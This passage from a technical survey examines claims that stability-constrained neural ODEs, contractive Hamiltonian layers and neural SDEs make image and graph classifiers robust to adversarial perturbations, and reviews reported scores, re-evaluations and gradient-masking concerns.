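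Stability in feature space also doesn't limit how much the feature extractor magnifies an image perturbation. If every feature within distance r of z(0) keeps its label, and the extractor can magnify an image perturbation by up to a factor of K, the guarantee covers image perturbations up to r/K. SODEF's training bounds neither r nor K. With an extractor trained on clean images, a change of 8/255 can produce a feature typical of another class, which the stable layer then pulls towards the wrong equilibrium. SODEF did help when Kang and colleagues perturbed the features directly. Its accuracy under FGSM was 59.9%, compared with 18.5% for a plain neural ODE.

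### The reported scores

To compare SODEF with adversarial training, Kang and colleagues froze a WRN-34-10 network trained with TRADES, removed its last layer and added SODEF with T = 5. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent under each attack in AutoAttack and under the full set, at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Attack | TRADES alone | TRADES with SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48 | 85.18 |
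| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 56.08 | 70.90 |
| APGD, DLR loss | 53.70 | 64.15 |
| FAB (nearest boundary) | 54.18 | 82.92 |
| Square | 59.12 | 62.21 |
| AutoAttack | 53.69 | 57.76 |

APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD, and DLR is a loss based on differences between class scores. Square, which uses no gradients, is the weakest of the four attacks on the TRADES network but the strongest on SODEF. This suggests that the ODE layer makes the gradients less useful for attacks. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the AutoAttack score rose from 59.42% to 67.75%.

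The largest robustness claims were for SODEF models whose extractors had no adversarial training. Kang and colleagues tested these models at different integration times T, using AutoAttack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The scores are percentages.

| T | CIFAR-100, APGD cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, Square | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.20 | 84.67 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
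| 5 | 21.05 | 87.05 | 4.87 | 3.34 |
| 6 | 23.67 | 87.20 | 4.33 | 4.52 |
| 7 | 69.67 | 86.90 | 30.66 | 24.22 |
| 8 | 85.33 | 86.33 | 78.80 | 80.16 |
| 10 | 86.88 | 86.75 | 79.10 | 82.81 |

Kang and colleagues attribute the rise to stability, since a longer integration gives a perturbation more time to die out. But 79.10% on CIFAR-100 is almost 20 points above the accuracy the TRADES network kept under attack on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset, at the same ℓ2 limit. The steady accuracy of about 86% under Square doesn't support the claim either, because Square was just as ineffective at T = 1, where the other attacks fooled the model on nearly every image. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based attack FAB was already failing before the jump. It found no adversarial images from T = 5 onwards, although the other attacks cut accuracy to 3.34% at T = 5.

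### How contraction could produce the jump

The equations suggest a different cause, although this is an inference, not a measurement on the trained networks. If the dynamics shrink gaps between trajectories at a rate λ, the derivative of z(T) with respect to z(0) is about e^(−λT). By the chain rule, the gradient reaching the feature extractor shrinks by the same factor. For λ = 3, the factor is 3 × 10⁻⁷ at T = 5 and 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ at T = 10.

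The gradient can vanish without any gain in robustness. The equation dz/dt = z − z³ has stable equilibria at −1 and 1, which can represent two classes, with the boundary between them at 0. If a clean feature starts at 0.3, an attacker has to shift it by just over 0.3 to change the class, regardless of the integration time T. But the derivative of z(T) with respect to the initial value falls from 0.0017 at T = 5 to 0.00000008 at T = 10, a factor of about 22,000.

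PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does not weaken the attack if it is accurate. However, some numerical errors do not shrink with the gradient, such as rounding errors and errors within an adjoint solver's absolute tolerance. Once the gradient is smaller than these errors, the computed sign is mostly noise, so an attack could go from succeeding to failing over a short range of T. For example, if λ = 3, the factor e^(−λT) falls 400-fold between T = 6 and T = 8.

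Saturation can also make the Square attack fail. In the two-class example, starting values of 0.2 and 0.3 both give exactly 1 at T = 10 in single precision, so comparing their scores does not show which is closer to the boundary.

Some of the jump could still be real, because contraction also shrinks perturbations of the features. A transfer attack can help separate the two effects, since it does not need gradients through the ODE layer. Kang and colleagues ran one on CIFAR-10 against the version with T = 5. PGD images made on a ResNet-18 without an ODE layer cut SODEF's accuracy to 34%, while PGD on SODEF itself cut it only to 55.59%. They named gradient masking as a possible reason. In an appendix, they reported the opposite for the model with the linear ODE block, where the direct attack cut accuracy to 29.2% and two transfer attacks cut it only to 43.9% and 51.3%. That result does not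 rule out gradient masking in the nonlinear model, which produced the high scores.

### The re-evaluation

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested SODEF with the TRADES extractor, using the original code and weights. The original evaluation had included a transfer attack from the TRADES network, and they found two flaws in it.

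First, AutoAttack by default returns the original image if the model already misclassifies it or if the attack fails. The TRADES network misclassified 14.5% of the clean images and withstood the attack on another 53.7%, so about two thirds of the "transferred" images were unperturbed. Second, once AutoAttack finds a wrong answer, it doesn't try to make the model more confident in it. Many of the remaining images therefore probably lay just beyond the TRADES network's decision boundary, where a small difference between the two models could restore the right label.

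Croce and colleagues instead ran 100 iterations of APGD on the TRADES network for every image with each of three losses. From each run, they kept the perturbation with the highest loss, even if it had not fooled that network. They counted the attack on an image as successful if any of its three perturbed versions fooled SODEF. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Limit | TRADES alone, AutoAttack | SODEF, AutoAttack images transferred | SODEF, APGD images transferred |
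|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 58.2 |

The better transfer attack removes the whole reported gain. SODEF's deficit of 1.7 points under ℓ∞ is 17 images, too few to show that the layer does harm. However, the comparison favours SODEF because it was tested only on transferred images.

The gain from SODEF also disappeared with a larger network, WRN-70-16, which scored 66.56% without the ODE layer and a reported 71.28% with it. The transfer attack cut the SODEF score to 65.02%, and the score was 64.20% when only images that withstood both this attack and AutoAttack counted as robust.

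The re-evaluation did not need a gradient through the solver, so debates about adjoint accuracy and adaptive steps do not affect it. If the ODE layer had pulled perturbed features back to the right class, the transferred images would not have fooled the classifier. Croce and colleagues did not re-test the models with T = 10 and no adversarial training, so the case against their scores rests on the attacks that failed and the gradient argument.

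### LyaNet

Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, avoid one weakness of SODEF by tying stability to the correct label. They use the classification loss V as the quantity that must decrease. In their model the image x enters the dynamics as an input, and the state η starts at zero for every image. Training penalises any violation of

dV/dt ≤ −κV

where κ sets the rate of decrease. If the condition holds throughout, the loss at time t is at most its initial value times e^(−κt).

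This leads to a robustness bound. A perturbation of size ε changes dV/dt by at most Lε, where L is a Lipschitz constant that covers both the loss and the dynamics. The condition becomes dV/dt ≤ −κV + Lε, and solving it up to time 1 gives

V(1) ≤ δ + (Lε/κ)·(1 − e^(−κ))

where δ is the bound on the final loss for the clean image. If the right-hand side stays below log 2, the true class has a probability above one half and the label is safe. With δ = 0.1, κ = 1 and ε = 8/255, L must be below about 30. But a ResNet-18 supplies the image-dependent part of the dynamics, so L includes the sensitivity of that whole network, and the training loss does not limit it. The bound also requires the decrease condition at every state a perturbed trajectory visits, which training on sampled states encourages but does not prove.

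Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues tested LyaNet with ten steps of PGD, each of size 2/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, LyaNet kept 41.0% accuracy, compared with 24.3% for the same architecture with ordinary training and 23.6% for a plain ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, LyaNet and the ResNet-18 both kept 8.9%. Under an ℓ2 limit of 127/255, LyaNet beat the ordinarily trained version by only 0.7 points on CIFAR-10. An undefended ResNet-18 usually falls close to zero under PGD at 8/255, so its 23.6% suggests that the attack was weak. None of the attacks was adaptive or gradient-free.

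### Time-dependent and fixed-time stability

Li, Xin and Liu (2022) extended SODEF to dynamics that change with time, in a model called ASODE. Time dependence makes the eigenvalue test less reliable, because some time-varying linear equations have solutions that grow even though their eigenvalues have negative real parts at every instant. According to Luo and colleagues, a deeper problem with both SODEF and ASODE is that they treat each clean training image as its own equilibrium, although a classifier only needs a perturbed feature to stay in the region of the correct class.

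FxTS-Net (2025) requires the state to converge within a time that the user sets, wherever it starts. For example, dz/dt = −z^(1/3) − z³ reaches exactly 0 within 2 time units from any start. Trajectories merge, so the layer would erase perturbations completely, which an ordinary neural ODE cannot do. But the slope of z^(1/3) is infinite at 0, so a network with the usual activation functions and finite weights can only approximate such dynamics. If the approximation is good, the gradient through the layer is almost zero, which makes a gradient-based score even harder to trust.

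### Zubov-Net

Luo and colleagues proposed Zubov-Net in their 2025 paper on aligned stability. It replaces the linear output layer with one learned function Wᵢ per class, which is 0 at that class's equilibrium and rises towards 1 away from it. The model predicts the class with the lowest value at time T. By Zubov's theorem, if Wᵢ satisfies a certain differential equation along the trajectories, the set where Wᵢ is below 1 is exactly the equilibrium's region of attraction, meaning the states that converge to it. Training penalises violations of the equation, and a further loss pushes the regions of different classes apart.

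The theory gives a safe radius of (1 − W(z(0))) / (L_φ·L_W), where W is the true class's function and L_φ and L_W are the Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and of W. The extractor's sensitivity therefore also limits the guarantee. The result assumes that the violation is exactly zero, which the construction seems to rule out. Zero violation would imply that the classes' regions do not overlap. But Wᵢ is defined as 1 − exp(−Vᵢ) with Vᵢ finite at every state, so each class's region covers the whole state space. Luo and colleagues leave approximate training to future work.

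They compared their model with SODEF, LyaNet and FxTS-Net, all with a ResNet-18 extractor. The iterative attacks took ten steps. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent at a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual one. Jitter is an iterative attack that uses a different loss from PGD. A dash means they left the model out of the AutoAttack comparison.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Jitter | AutoAttack |
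|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.11 | 30.99 | 51.97 | 6.90 | – |
| SODEF | 90.19 | 40.88 | 57.15 | 20.02 | – |
| LyaNet | 88.34 | 48.08 | 55.16 | 20.55 | 4.32 |
| FxTS-Net | 88.52 | 48.18 | 55.86 | 22.14 | – |
| Zubov-Net | 91.29 | 53.77 | 59.37 | 37.78 | 6.84 |

The PGD column is not credible. The undefended ResNet-18 keeps 51.97% accuracy, almost the same as its 52.48% at half the perturbation size, and single-step FGSM lowers accuracy more than ten steps of PGD. Under AutoAttack, Zubov-Net's accuracy falls from 59.37% to 6.84% and LyaNet's from 55.16% to 4.32%. A transfer attack from other networks also cuts Zubov-Net's accuracy to 23.11%, far below its score under direct PGD. Luo and colleagues describe AutoAttack as an adaptive attack, although it does not account for the solver.

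One of their ablations also counts against the idea that more stability means more robustness. They relaxed Zubov's equation to an inequality, which let W decrease twice as fast along the trajectories. Clean accuracy fell from 90.74% to 89.81%, and average accuracy over ten kinds of noise and attack fell from 65.72% to 64.33%.

Zubov-Net did best when combined with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at 16/255, Zubov-Net trained with TRADES kept 25.81% accuracy, compared with 12.25% to 25.13% for three adversarially trained networks with no ODE layer.

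## Do contractive or energy-preserving dynamics do better?

SODEF's stability conditions apply only near certain equilibrium points. Contractive dynamics are more strongly constrained, since the gap between any two trajectories must shrink from the start. Energy-preserving dynamics keep one quantity constant along each trajectory, so the state neither dies out nor grows without limit. Contractive layers have a better bound than Grönwall's and perform well under random noise. But contraction also pulls the classes together, and researchers have tested these models mostly on small problems, with weak attacks or none.

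### The logarithmic-norm bound

Let u = z̃ − z be the gap between a perturbed and a clean trajectory.

1. The squared length of the gap changes at the rate d‖u‖²/dt = 2uᵀ(f(z̃) − f(z)).
2. The difference f(z̃) − f(z) equals J̄u, where J̄ is the average of the Jacobian J along the straight line between the two states.
3. Only the symmetric part of J̄, which is ½(J̄ + J̄ᵀ), affects uᵀJ̄u, because the rest only rotates the gap. So uᵀJ̄u ≤ μ‖u‖², where μ is the largest eigenvalue that the symmetric part of J has at any state.
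4. It follows that d‖u‖/dt ≤ μ‖u‖, and integrating from 0 to T gives

‖z̃(T) − z(T)‖ ≤ e^(μT) ‖z̃(0) − z(0)‖

The number μ is the logarithmic norm. Unlike the Lipschitz constant L in Grönwall's bound, it can be negative. For dz/dt = −3z, L is 3 and μ is −3, so the new bound gives the exact rate at which perturbations shrink.

For example, let dz/dt = Az, where A has rows (−2, 3) and (−1, −2). The symmetric part of A has rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2) and eigenvalues −1 and −3, so μ = −1. By the bound, a perturbation at T = 1 is at most 0.37 times its initial size. The true worst-case factor is 0.23, whereas Grönwall's bound, with L = 3.83, gives a factor of 46.

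Requiring a negative μ is stricter than requiring eigenvalues with negative real parts. The earlier matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1) has both eigenvalues at −1, but its μ is 4, which reflects temporary growth that the eigenvalues don't show.

The bound holds for the exact solution, but a coarse solver can break it. A single Euler step of length 1 on the equation dz/dt = Az can enlarge a perturbation 3.2 times. Ten Euler steps of length 0.1 shrink every perturbation to at most 0.46 times its original size.

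### The price of contraction

A layer with negative μ everywhere pulls every pair of states together, including states from different classes. Suppose dz/dt = −z and two classes have features at −1 and 1. At T = 1 the features are at −0.37 and 0.37, and an attacker's shift of 0.1 has shrunk to 0.037. The shift is still a tenth of the distance to the class boundary. To restore the original scores, the output layer needs weights 2.7 times as large, which magnify the shift by the same factor.

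Uneven contraction could do better. Suppose dz₁/dt = 0 and dz₂/dt = −3z₂, and only z₁ distinguishes the classes. The layer then removes most of any disturbance in z₂. This helps against random noise, which spreads over all directions, but an attacker will perturb z₁ wherever the feature extractor allows it.

Luo and colleagues make a similar objection to layers that force all states towards one equilibrium, because features from different classes end up close together. They tested such a layer, Proj-NODE, which corrects the dynamics at each state so that a learned Lyapunov function always decreases. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on clean images was 90.03%, compared with 91.45% for a plain neural ODE. Under eight kinds of image corruption, it averaged 76.21%, compared with 74.38% for the plain neural ODE. SODEF, which does not force all classes towards one point, did slightly better than Proj-NODE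 on both measures.

### Contractive Hamiltonian networks

A Hamiltonian system describes motion through an energy function H. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, built a layer from such a system with damping:

dz/dt = (S − γI)∇H(z)

The matrix S is skew-symmetric and moves the state along surfaces of equal energy, while the damping γ lowers the energy. H combines a learned term, with weights K, and a small quadratic term with coefficient κ. If the curvature of H always lies between c₁ and c₂, the system is contractive once γ is large enough. With S scaled so that SSᵀ = I, the condition is

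γ ≥ √( (α² + r) / (1 − α² − r) ), where α = (c₂ − c₁)/(c₂ + c₁)

and r > 0 sets the contraction rate. Training alternates between updating the weights and recomputing γ, so the layer stays contractive without a penalty in the loss. Zakwan and colleagues have no proof that this procedure converges, but it always did in their experiments.

The guarantee can be very weak. The proved decay rate is proportional to r, which was 10⁻⁹ in a test on two-dimensional data, so the theorem guaranteed almost no shrinkage there. The measured sensitivity of the output to earlier states was between 0.32 and 1, so the layer did damp disturbances in practice. Sensitivity in this range also means that the attacker's gradient would not vanish, whereas it may have in SODEF.

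The required damping can also make the solver amplify disturbances. The MNIST experiment used κ = 0.0004 and Euler steps of 0.1. If the largest eigenvalue of KᵀK were 1, the damping γ would have to be about 25, and one Euler step would multiply some disturbances by −1.5. The trained weights may have been small enough to avoid this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it because it covers only the continuous equation. Zakwan and colleagues leave solvers that preserve contraction to future work.

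Their MNIST networks have one convolution, then 4, 8 or 12 layers, and a softmax output. They compared the contractive network with a residual network and with H-DNN, a Hamiltonian network without damping. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Accuracies in the noise columns are averages over ten noisy copies of the test set.

| Layers | Network | Clean | Gaussian noise, variance 0.2 | 20% of pixels set to black or white |
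|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Residual | 97.01 | 52.56 | 42.02 |
| 4 | H-DNN | 94.60 | 26.65 | 23.83 |
| 4 | Contractive | 92.38 | 77.69 | 63.84 |
| 8 | Residual | 97.28 | 30.56 | 28.11 |
| 8 | H-DNN | 95.17 | 49.88 | 45.62 |
| 8 | Contractive | 89.01 | 81.85 | 72.18 |
| 12 | Residual | 96.86 | 34.04 | 29.80 |
| 12 | H-DNN | 95.23 | 23.53 | 22.75 |
| 12 | Contractive | 89.76 | 80.97 | 72.82 |

The contractive network is far more accurate than the residual network on noisy images but 5 to 8 points less accurate on clean ones. That is a large drop for MNIST, where even small networks make few errors.

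Zakwan and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks and left them for future work. Resistance to noise is weak evidence of resistance to attacks, because an attacker can put the whole length of a perturbation into the most harmful direction. Gaussian noise with variance 0.2 on each of 784 pixels has a total length of about 12.5, but its typical size along any single direction is 0.45.

### Why conserving energy is not enough

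H-DNN is a direct test of energy preservation because its dynamics are those of the contractive network without the damping and the quadratic term. Its energy stays constant as long as its weights do. Under noise, it did worse than the residual network at 4 and 12 layers and better only at 8.

Conservation gives little protection because it prevents the logarithmic norm from being negative. The Jacobian of an undamped Hamiltonian system is a skew-symmetric matrix times a symmetric one, and such a product has zero trace. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian's symmetric part therefore add up to zero, so the largest, which is the Euclidean logarithmic norm, cannot be negative. An energy-preserving layer therefore cannot be contractive, and at best it keeps all distances the same, as a rotation does. SONet's blocks without damping have the same limit.

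Most energy-preserving systems do not preserve distances between points. Suppose a point circles the origin with an angular speed equal to the square of its radius, which conserves the energy H = r⁴/4. If two points start at the same angle with radii 1 and 1.1, each keeps its energy, but the outer one runs ahead, and by T = 10 the gap between them has grown from 0.1 to 1.8.

### Orthogonal weights

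Purohit uses the Cayley transform to make the convolutions in *Ortho-ODE* orthogonal. The transform, Q = (I − B)(I + B)⁻¹, turns any skew-symmetric matrix B into an orthogonal matrix Q. Subtracting a convolution's transpose from the convolution gives a skew-symmetric B, and a Fourier transform replaces the large matrix inverse with many small ones. The extra transforms made the model the slowest in the comparison.

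Purohit links the method to contraction, but orthogonal weights fix the size of the Jacobian without determining the sign of its logarithmic norm μ. The linear layers dz/dt = z, dz/dt = −z and dz/dt = Rz, where R is a 90-degree rotation, all have orthogonal weights and L = 1. Their values of μ are 1, −1 and 0, so at T = 1 the first magnifies every perturbation by a factor of 2.7, the second shrinks it by the same factor, and the third leaves its size unchanged.

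On CIFAR-10, *Ortho-ODE* reached 85.69% accuracy on clean images, compared with 91.12% for a ten-layer residual network and 82.7% for a plain neural ODE. Under PGD at 0.3, its accuracy was 11.4%, lower than that of the plain neural ODE (12.56%) and TisODE (13.1%). Purohit concludes there is no clear evidence of an advantage over TisODE.

The CIFAR scores look no more reliable than the MNIST ones. *Ortho-ODE* kept 50.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 0.2 but only 36.89% under FGSM at 8/255. If both limits are in ℓ∞, PGD, the stronger attack, reduced accuracy less even though its perturbation limit was over six times as large. Purohit does not state the norm or the number of steps for PGD. On CIFAR-100, the plain neural ODE was also more accurate on images with Gaussian noise (56.21%) than on clean ones (52.91%).

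### The smallest weight change that reaches a target

De Marinis and colleagues control μ directly. Their layer is dz/dt = σ(Az + b), where σ is a smoothed leaky ReLU with slopes between 0.1 and 1. Its Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of these slopes, so the bound on μ must hold for every possible D. The activation function can turn a contractive linear layer into one that may magnify perturbations. The matrix A from the first example has μ = −1, but if the slope is 1 for the first entry and 0.1 for the second, DA has rows (−2, 3) and (−0.1, −0.2), and μ rises to +0.61.

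The method has four steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. For a weight change of a fixed size, search for the change to A that does most to bring the worst-case eigenvalues down to a target δ.
3. Adjust the size until the worst-case μ equals δ, which gives approximately the smallest change that reaches the target.
4. Freeze the new A and retrain the other weights, with the norm of the output weights fixed at 1.

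The last step stops the output layer from undoing the contraction by growing. The remaining norms of the feature extractor keep their values from ordinary training, so the extractor stays as sensitive as it was. If three convolutions can each double a perturbation, the network can still magnify it eightfold when δ = 0. The procedure takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Changing A takes seconds for a 64 by 64 matrix and minutes for a 1,000 by 1,000 one.

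De Marinis and colleagues used a 64-dimensional ODE block and attacked the images with FGSM and its ℓ2 version. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and at the largest FGSM perturbation they tried. "Shift" adds a multiple of the identity matrix to A. "Non-expansive" uses dz/dt = −Aᵀσ(Az + b), whose Jacobian, −AᵀDA, never has a positive eigenvalue.

| Dataset and perturbation | Ordinary | Smallest change | Shift | Non-expansive |
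|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 97.67 | 97.72 | 91.01 | 90.20 |
| MNIST, 0.12 | 6.20 | 46.89 | 44.03 | 43.72 |
| FashionMNIST, clean | 88.24 | 88.44 | 84.04 | 83.32 |
| FashionMNIST, 0.06 | 10.94 | 43.96 | 45.97 | 41.43 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 74.62 | 76.23 | 75.13 | 75.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.006 | 32.11 | 47.27 | 43.30 | 41.03 |
| SVHN, clean | 91.73 | 92.18 | 91.57 | 90.71 |
| SVHN, 0.012 | 28.20 | 53.25 | 48.17 | 47.86 |

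The method trades clean accuracy for robustness, but the comparison doesn't show this. De Marinis and colleagues chose δ by cross-validation separately for each perturbation size, so the clean score and the score under attack probably come from different models, one with a loose target and one with a tight target. They expected this trade-off, and their validation results confirm it. The non-expansive network has no δ to tune, and it loses 7.5 points of clean accuracy on MNIST and 4.9 on FashionMNIST.

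The perturbations on colour images are also very small. The largest on CIFAR-10, 0.006, is about a fifth of the usual 8/255, and it is already enough to fool the best model on more than half the images. The experiments do show that μ matters under a weak attack, since every method that lowers it beats the ordinary network. One baseline used only SODEF's fixed output layer, which had accounted for most of the gain in Kang and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 experiment. Here that layer raised accuracy by less than one point on MNIST at 0.12 and lowered it by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 at 0.006.

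### Suppressing finite-time Lyapunov exponents

The logarithmic norm μ is a worst case over all states, so bounding it restricts the layer even where there are no data. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent covers only one actual trajectory and never exceeds μ. For the matrix A in the first example, the exponent over T = 1 is −1.46, while μ is −1.

*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* adds the average of max(λ, δ) over the training points to the loss, where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent from time 0 to a chosen time T₁. The threshold δ is 0.05, so the penalty does not act on trajectories that stretch perturbations by less than about 10% over the first two time units. The penalty requires differentiating a derivative, and the amount of computation grows with the square of T₁.

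The experiments use 4,000 points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents, with T = 10. In the trained networks, the starting points with the largest exponents form a ridge that closely follows the decision boundary, as expected, since the dynamics must push the two classes apart there.

Penalising the whole interval barely changed the classification, because the output layer adjusted its weights to compensate for the shorter trajectories, as in the one-dimensional example with classes at −1 and 1. Penalising only the early part, up to T₁ = 2 for one network and 6 for the other, widened the band of uncertain predictions around the boundary and still separated the classes.

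The paper describes this as better adversarial robustness but reports no attack. A wider uncertain band makes the model less confident near the boundary, which may help detect attacks. Widening the band does not by itself move the boundary, so a shift of just over 0.1 can still change the label of a point 0.1 away from it. The paper leaves image classification to future work.

### Solvers and attacks

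Two of these four methods avoid the objection that an adaptive solver or an inaccurate adjoint solve distorts the gradient. Zakwan and colleagues used fixed Euler steps of 0.1 and ordinary backpropagation. The Lyapunov-exponent experiments also used Euler steps of 0.1 with automatic differentiation, and shorter steps or higher-order solvers did not change the dynamics qualitatively. But neither work ran an adversarial attack, so neither reports a robust accuracy figure that a distorted gradient could affect. De Marinis and colleagues did run attacks, as did Purohit, but neither paper names the solver or describes how the gradient was computed. None of the four works used a gradient-free or adaptive attack.

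The fixed-step methods would be easy to attack properly, because PGD with many steps and several loss functions applies to them without modification. The contractive Hamiltonian network on CIFAR-10 would be a useful test case.

### Graph networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's features and those of its neighbours. In a continuous version, the nodes' features evolve together under a differential equation that depends on the edges. According to Luo and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues showed that Lyapunov stability alone is not enough for robustness when there are several classes, and proposed a Hamiltonian design with a learned energy function. Other researchers have used fractional-order dynamics in graph networks to get tighter bounds on the output.

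An attacker can change node features, as in an image attack, but can also add or remove edges or insert new nodes. The attack is usually limited to a set number of edges or nodes. Edges are either present or absent, so a gradient attack first treats them as continuous values and then rounds the result. In a poisoning attack, the changes happen before training, so they also affect the model's learned weights.

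Edge attacks fall outside the logarithmic-norm bound, because they change f and leave the starting state alone. If the altered edges change f by at most η at every state, the gap obeys du/dt ≤ μu + η, so

u(T) ≤ e^(μT)·u(0) + η·(e^(μT) − 1)/μ

With u(0) = 0, η = 0.1 and T = 1, the gap is at most 0.063 for μ = −1, 0.1 for μ = 0 and 0.17 for μ = 1. Contraction limits the gap but cannot make it shrink to zero over time, because the attack acts throughout. Conserving energy does not directly help, because the energy depends on the edges, so the dynamics on the attacked graph conserve a different quantity.

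Fractional-order dynamics replace the ordinary time derivative with one of order β between 0 and 1, so that the state depends on its whole history. The equation becomes

z(t) = z(0) + (1/Γ(β)) ∫₀ᵗ (t − s)^(β−1) f(z(s)) ds

where Γ is the gamma function, and β = 1 gives an ordinary neural ODE. The factor e^(LT) in Grönwall's bound becomes the Mittag-Leffler function E_β(LTᵝ), which generalises the exponential. Whether this is tighter depends on L and T. For β = ½, L = 0.5 and T = 10, the bound allows 24-fold growth, against 148-fold for the ordinary equation. For L = 2 and T = 1, it allows 109-fold growth, against 7-fold.

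Fractional layers also damp perturbations more slowly. With f = −3z and β = ½, a perturbation shrinks to 0.18 of its original size at T = 1, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary equation. At T = 10, it is 0.06 for the fractional equation and about 10⁻¹³ for the ordinary one. The slower decay keeps the attacker's gradient large enough to use, so a fractional model's scores are less likely to come from a vanishing gradient.

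Attacks on graph models are often crafted against a standard graph network and then transferred to the defended model. These attacks don't account for the defended model's differential equation, so they can easily make it look more robust than it is. An adaptive attack has to differentiate through the model's solver with respect to both the features and the relaxed edges.

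## Does adding noise to the dynamics make a neural SDE classifier robust?

A neural SDE (neural stochastic differential equation) adds random noise to the dynamics of a neural ODE, usually in both training and classification. The main theoretical argument for the robustness of neural SDEs is that noise can make two trajectories converge even when the dynamics without noise push them apart. This result requires strong noise and holds for a typical run of the model, but the gap averaged over runs can still grow. Noise also makes the attacker's gradient unreliable unless the attack averages over many runs. In the one experiment whose attack did this, noise helped adversarially trained networks a little and did not help networks trained on clean images.

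### The equation and its special cases

A neural SDE has the form

dz = f(z, t) dt + G(z, t) dW

The drift f plays the same role as in a neural ODE, and the diffusion G sets the size of the noise. W is Brownian motion, whose change over a time h is a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and variance h, independent of all earlier changes. The simplest solver, the Euler–Maruyama method, adds noise to each Euler step:

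zₙ₊₁ = zₙ + h·f(zₙ) + √h·G(zₙ)·ξₙ

where ξₙ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian numbers. The square root keeps the total noise independent of the step length, since ten steps of 0.1 add the same variance as one step of 1. With h = 1, the formula describes a residual network with noise after every block.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural SDE*, proposed the model for image classification and showed that several kinds of noise correspond to a choice of G:

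| Noise | G |
|---|---|
| Additive | σ times the identity matrix |
| Multiplicative | σz |
| Dropout | √((1 − p)/p) · f(z), entry by entry |

Dropout sets each entry of f to zero with probability 1 − p and divides the rest by p. This multiplies each entry by a random factor with mean 1 and variance (1 − p)/p, which the neural SDE replaces with a Gaussian factor with the same mean and variance. The two add the same amount of noise only when the steps have length 1. Over ten steps of 0.1, ordinary dropout adds about a third as much noise as the SDE, measured by standard deviation, and its noise vanishes as the steps get shorter.

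### How noise can stabilise a trajectory

Suppose each step multiplies a number by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one increase and one decrease together multiply the number by 0.75. Most sequences therefore shrink, while a few very large ones keep the average constant.

The scalar equation dz = az dt + σz dW behaves in the same way. Itô's formula, the chain rule for stochastic equations, shows that log z drifts at the rate a − σ²/2, so the solution is

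z(t) = z(0)·exp((a − σ²/2)t + σW(t))

If σ² > 2a, every path tends to zero with probability 1, even when a is positive. The mean is still z(0)·e^(at), the same as without noise. Liu and colleagues simulated a = 1 with σ = 2.8. At t = 1, the median path has shrunk to 0.054 of its starting value, but the mean has grown by a factor of 2.7 and about 15% of paths have grown. (Their paper prints the exponent as (1 − σ²)t, which puts the threshold at σ = 1. The correct threshold is √2.)

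They then extended the result to networks. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f, let G = σz, and let a single Brownian motion drive all entries of the state. The gap u between two trajectories then satisfies, with probability 1,

limsup as t → ∞ of (1/t)·log‖u(t)‖ ≤ −(σ²/2 − L)

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially if σ² > 2L. For L = 5, this condition requires σ to exceed about 3.2. In a solver with steps of 0.1, such noise typically changes the state at each step by an amount about as large as the state itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that noise this strong would also remove the useful features.

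The limit is also weak evidence about a classifier that stops at T = 1. With a = 1 and σ = 1.5, which meet the condition, 47% of paths are larger at T = 1 than at the start.

The proof does not cover the other kinds of noise. Dropout noise is independent in each entry. If multiplicative noise is independent too, the same theorem gives a rate of L + σ²/2 − σ²/n for n entries. This rate is positive for n ≥ 2, so the theorem does not show that the gap between trajectories shrinks. Additive noise cancels when one trajectory is subtracted from the other, so with a linear drift the gap is exactly the same as in the neural ODE.

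### Shared noise and fresh noise

The proof assumes that the same Brownian path drives both the clean and the perturbed input. A deployed classifier normally draws fresh noise for each run, so two runs on the same image end in different states. With no drift and additive noise of σ = 0.5, the difference between those states has a standard deviation of 0.71 at T = 1.

The result for shared noise is still relevant if the classifier averages its scores over many runs. The average score for one input does not depend on the noise used for another, so a proof can pair the runs in any way, including with shared noise. But the change in the average score then depends on the average gap, which in the scalar example grows as e^(at), the same as Grönwall's bound.

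Noise helps more when the score is bounded, because a rare, enormous gap can then change the score only by a limited amount. Suppose the score changes by at most the size of the gap and never by more than 1. With a = 1, σ = 2.8 and a starting gap of 0.1, the average change at T = 1 is then at most 0.08, compared with 0.27 without noise. However, the noise multiplies the clean state and the gap by the same random factor. Starts of 1 and 1.1 keep the ratio 1.1 on every path, so the differences between classes shrink along with the perturbation, as they do in contractive layers.

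### Why the attack must average

An attack on a randomised classifier needs the gradient of the average loss, which equals the average of the gradients. Athalye and colleagues use this in a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). At each PGD step, the attacker runs the model several times with independent noise, backpropagates through each run and averages the gradients.

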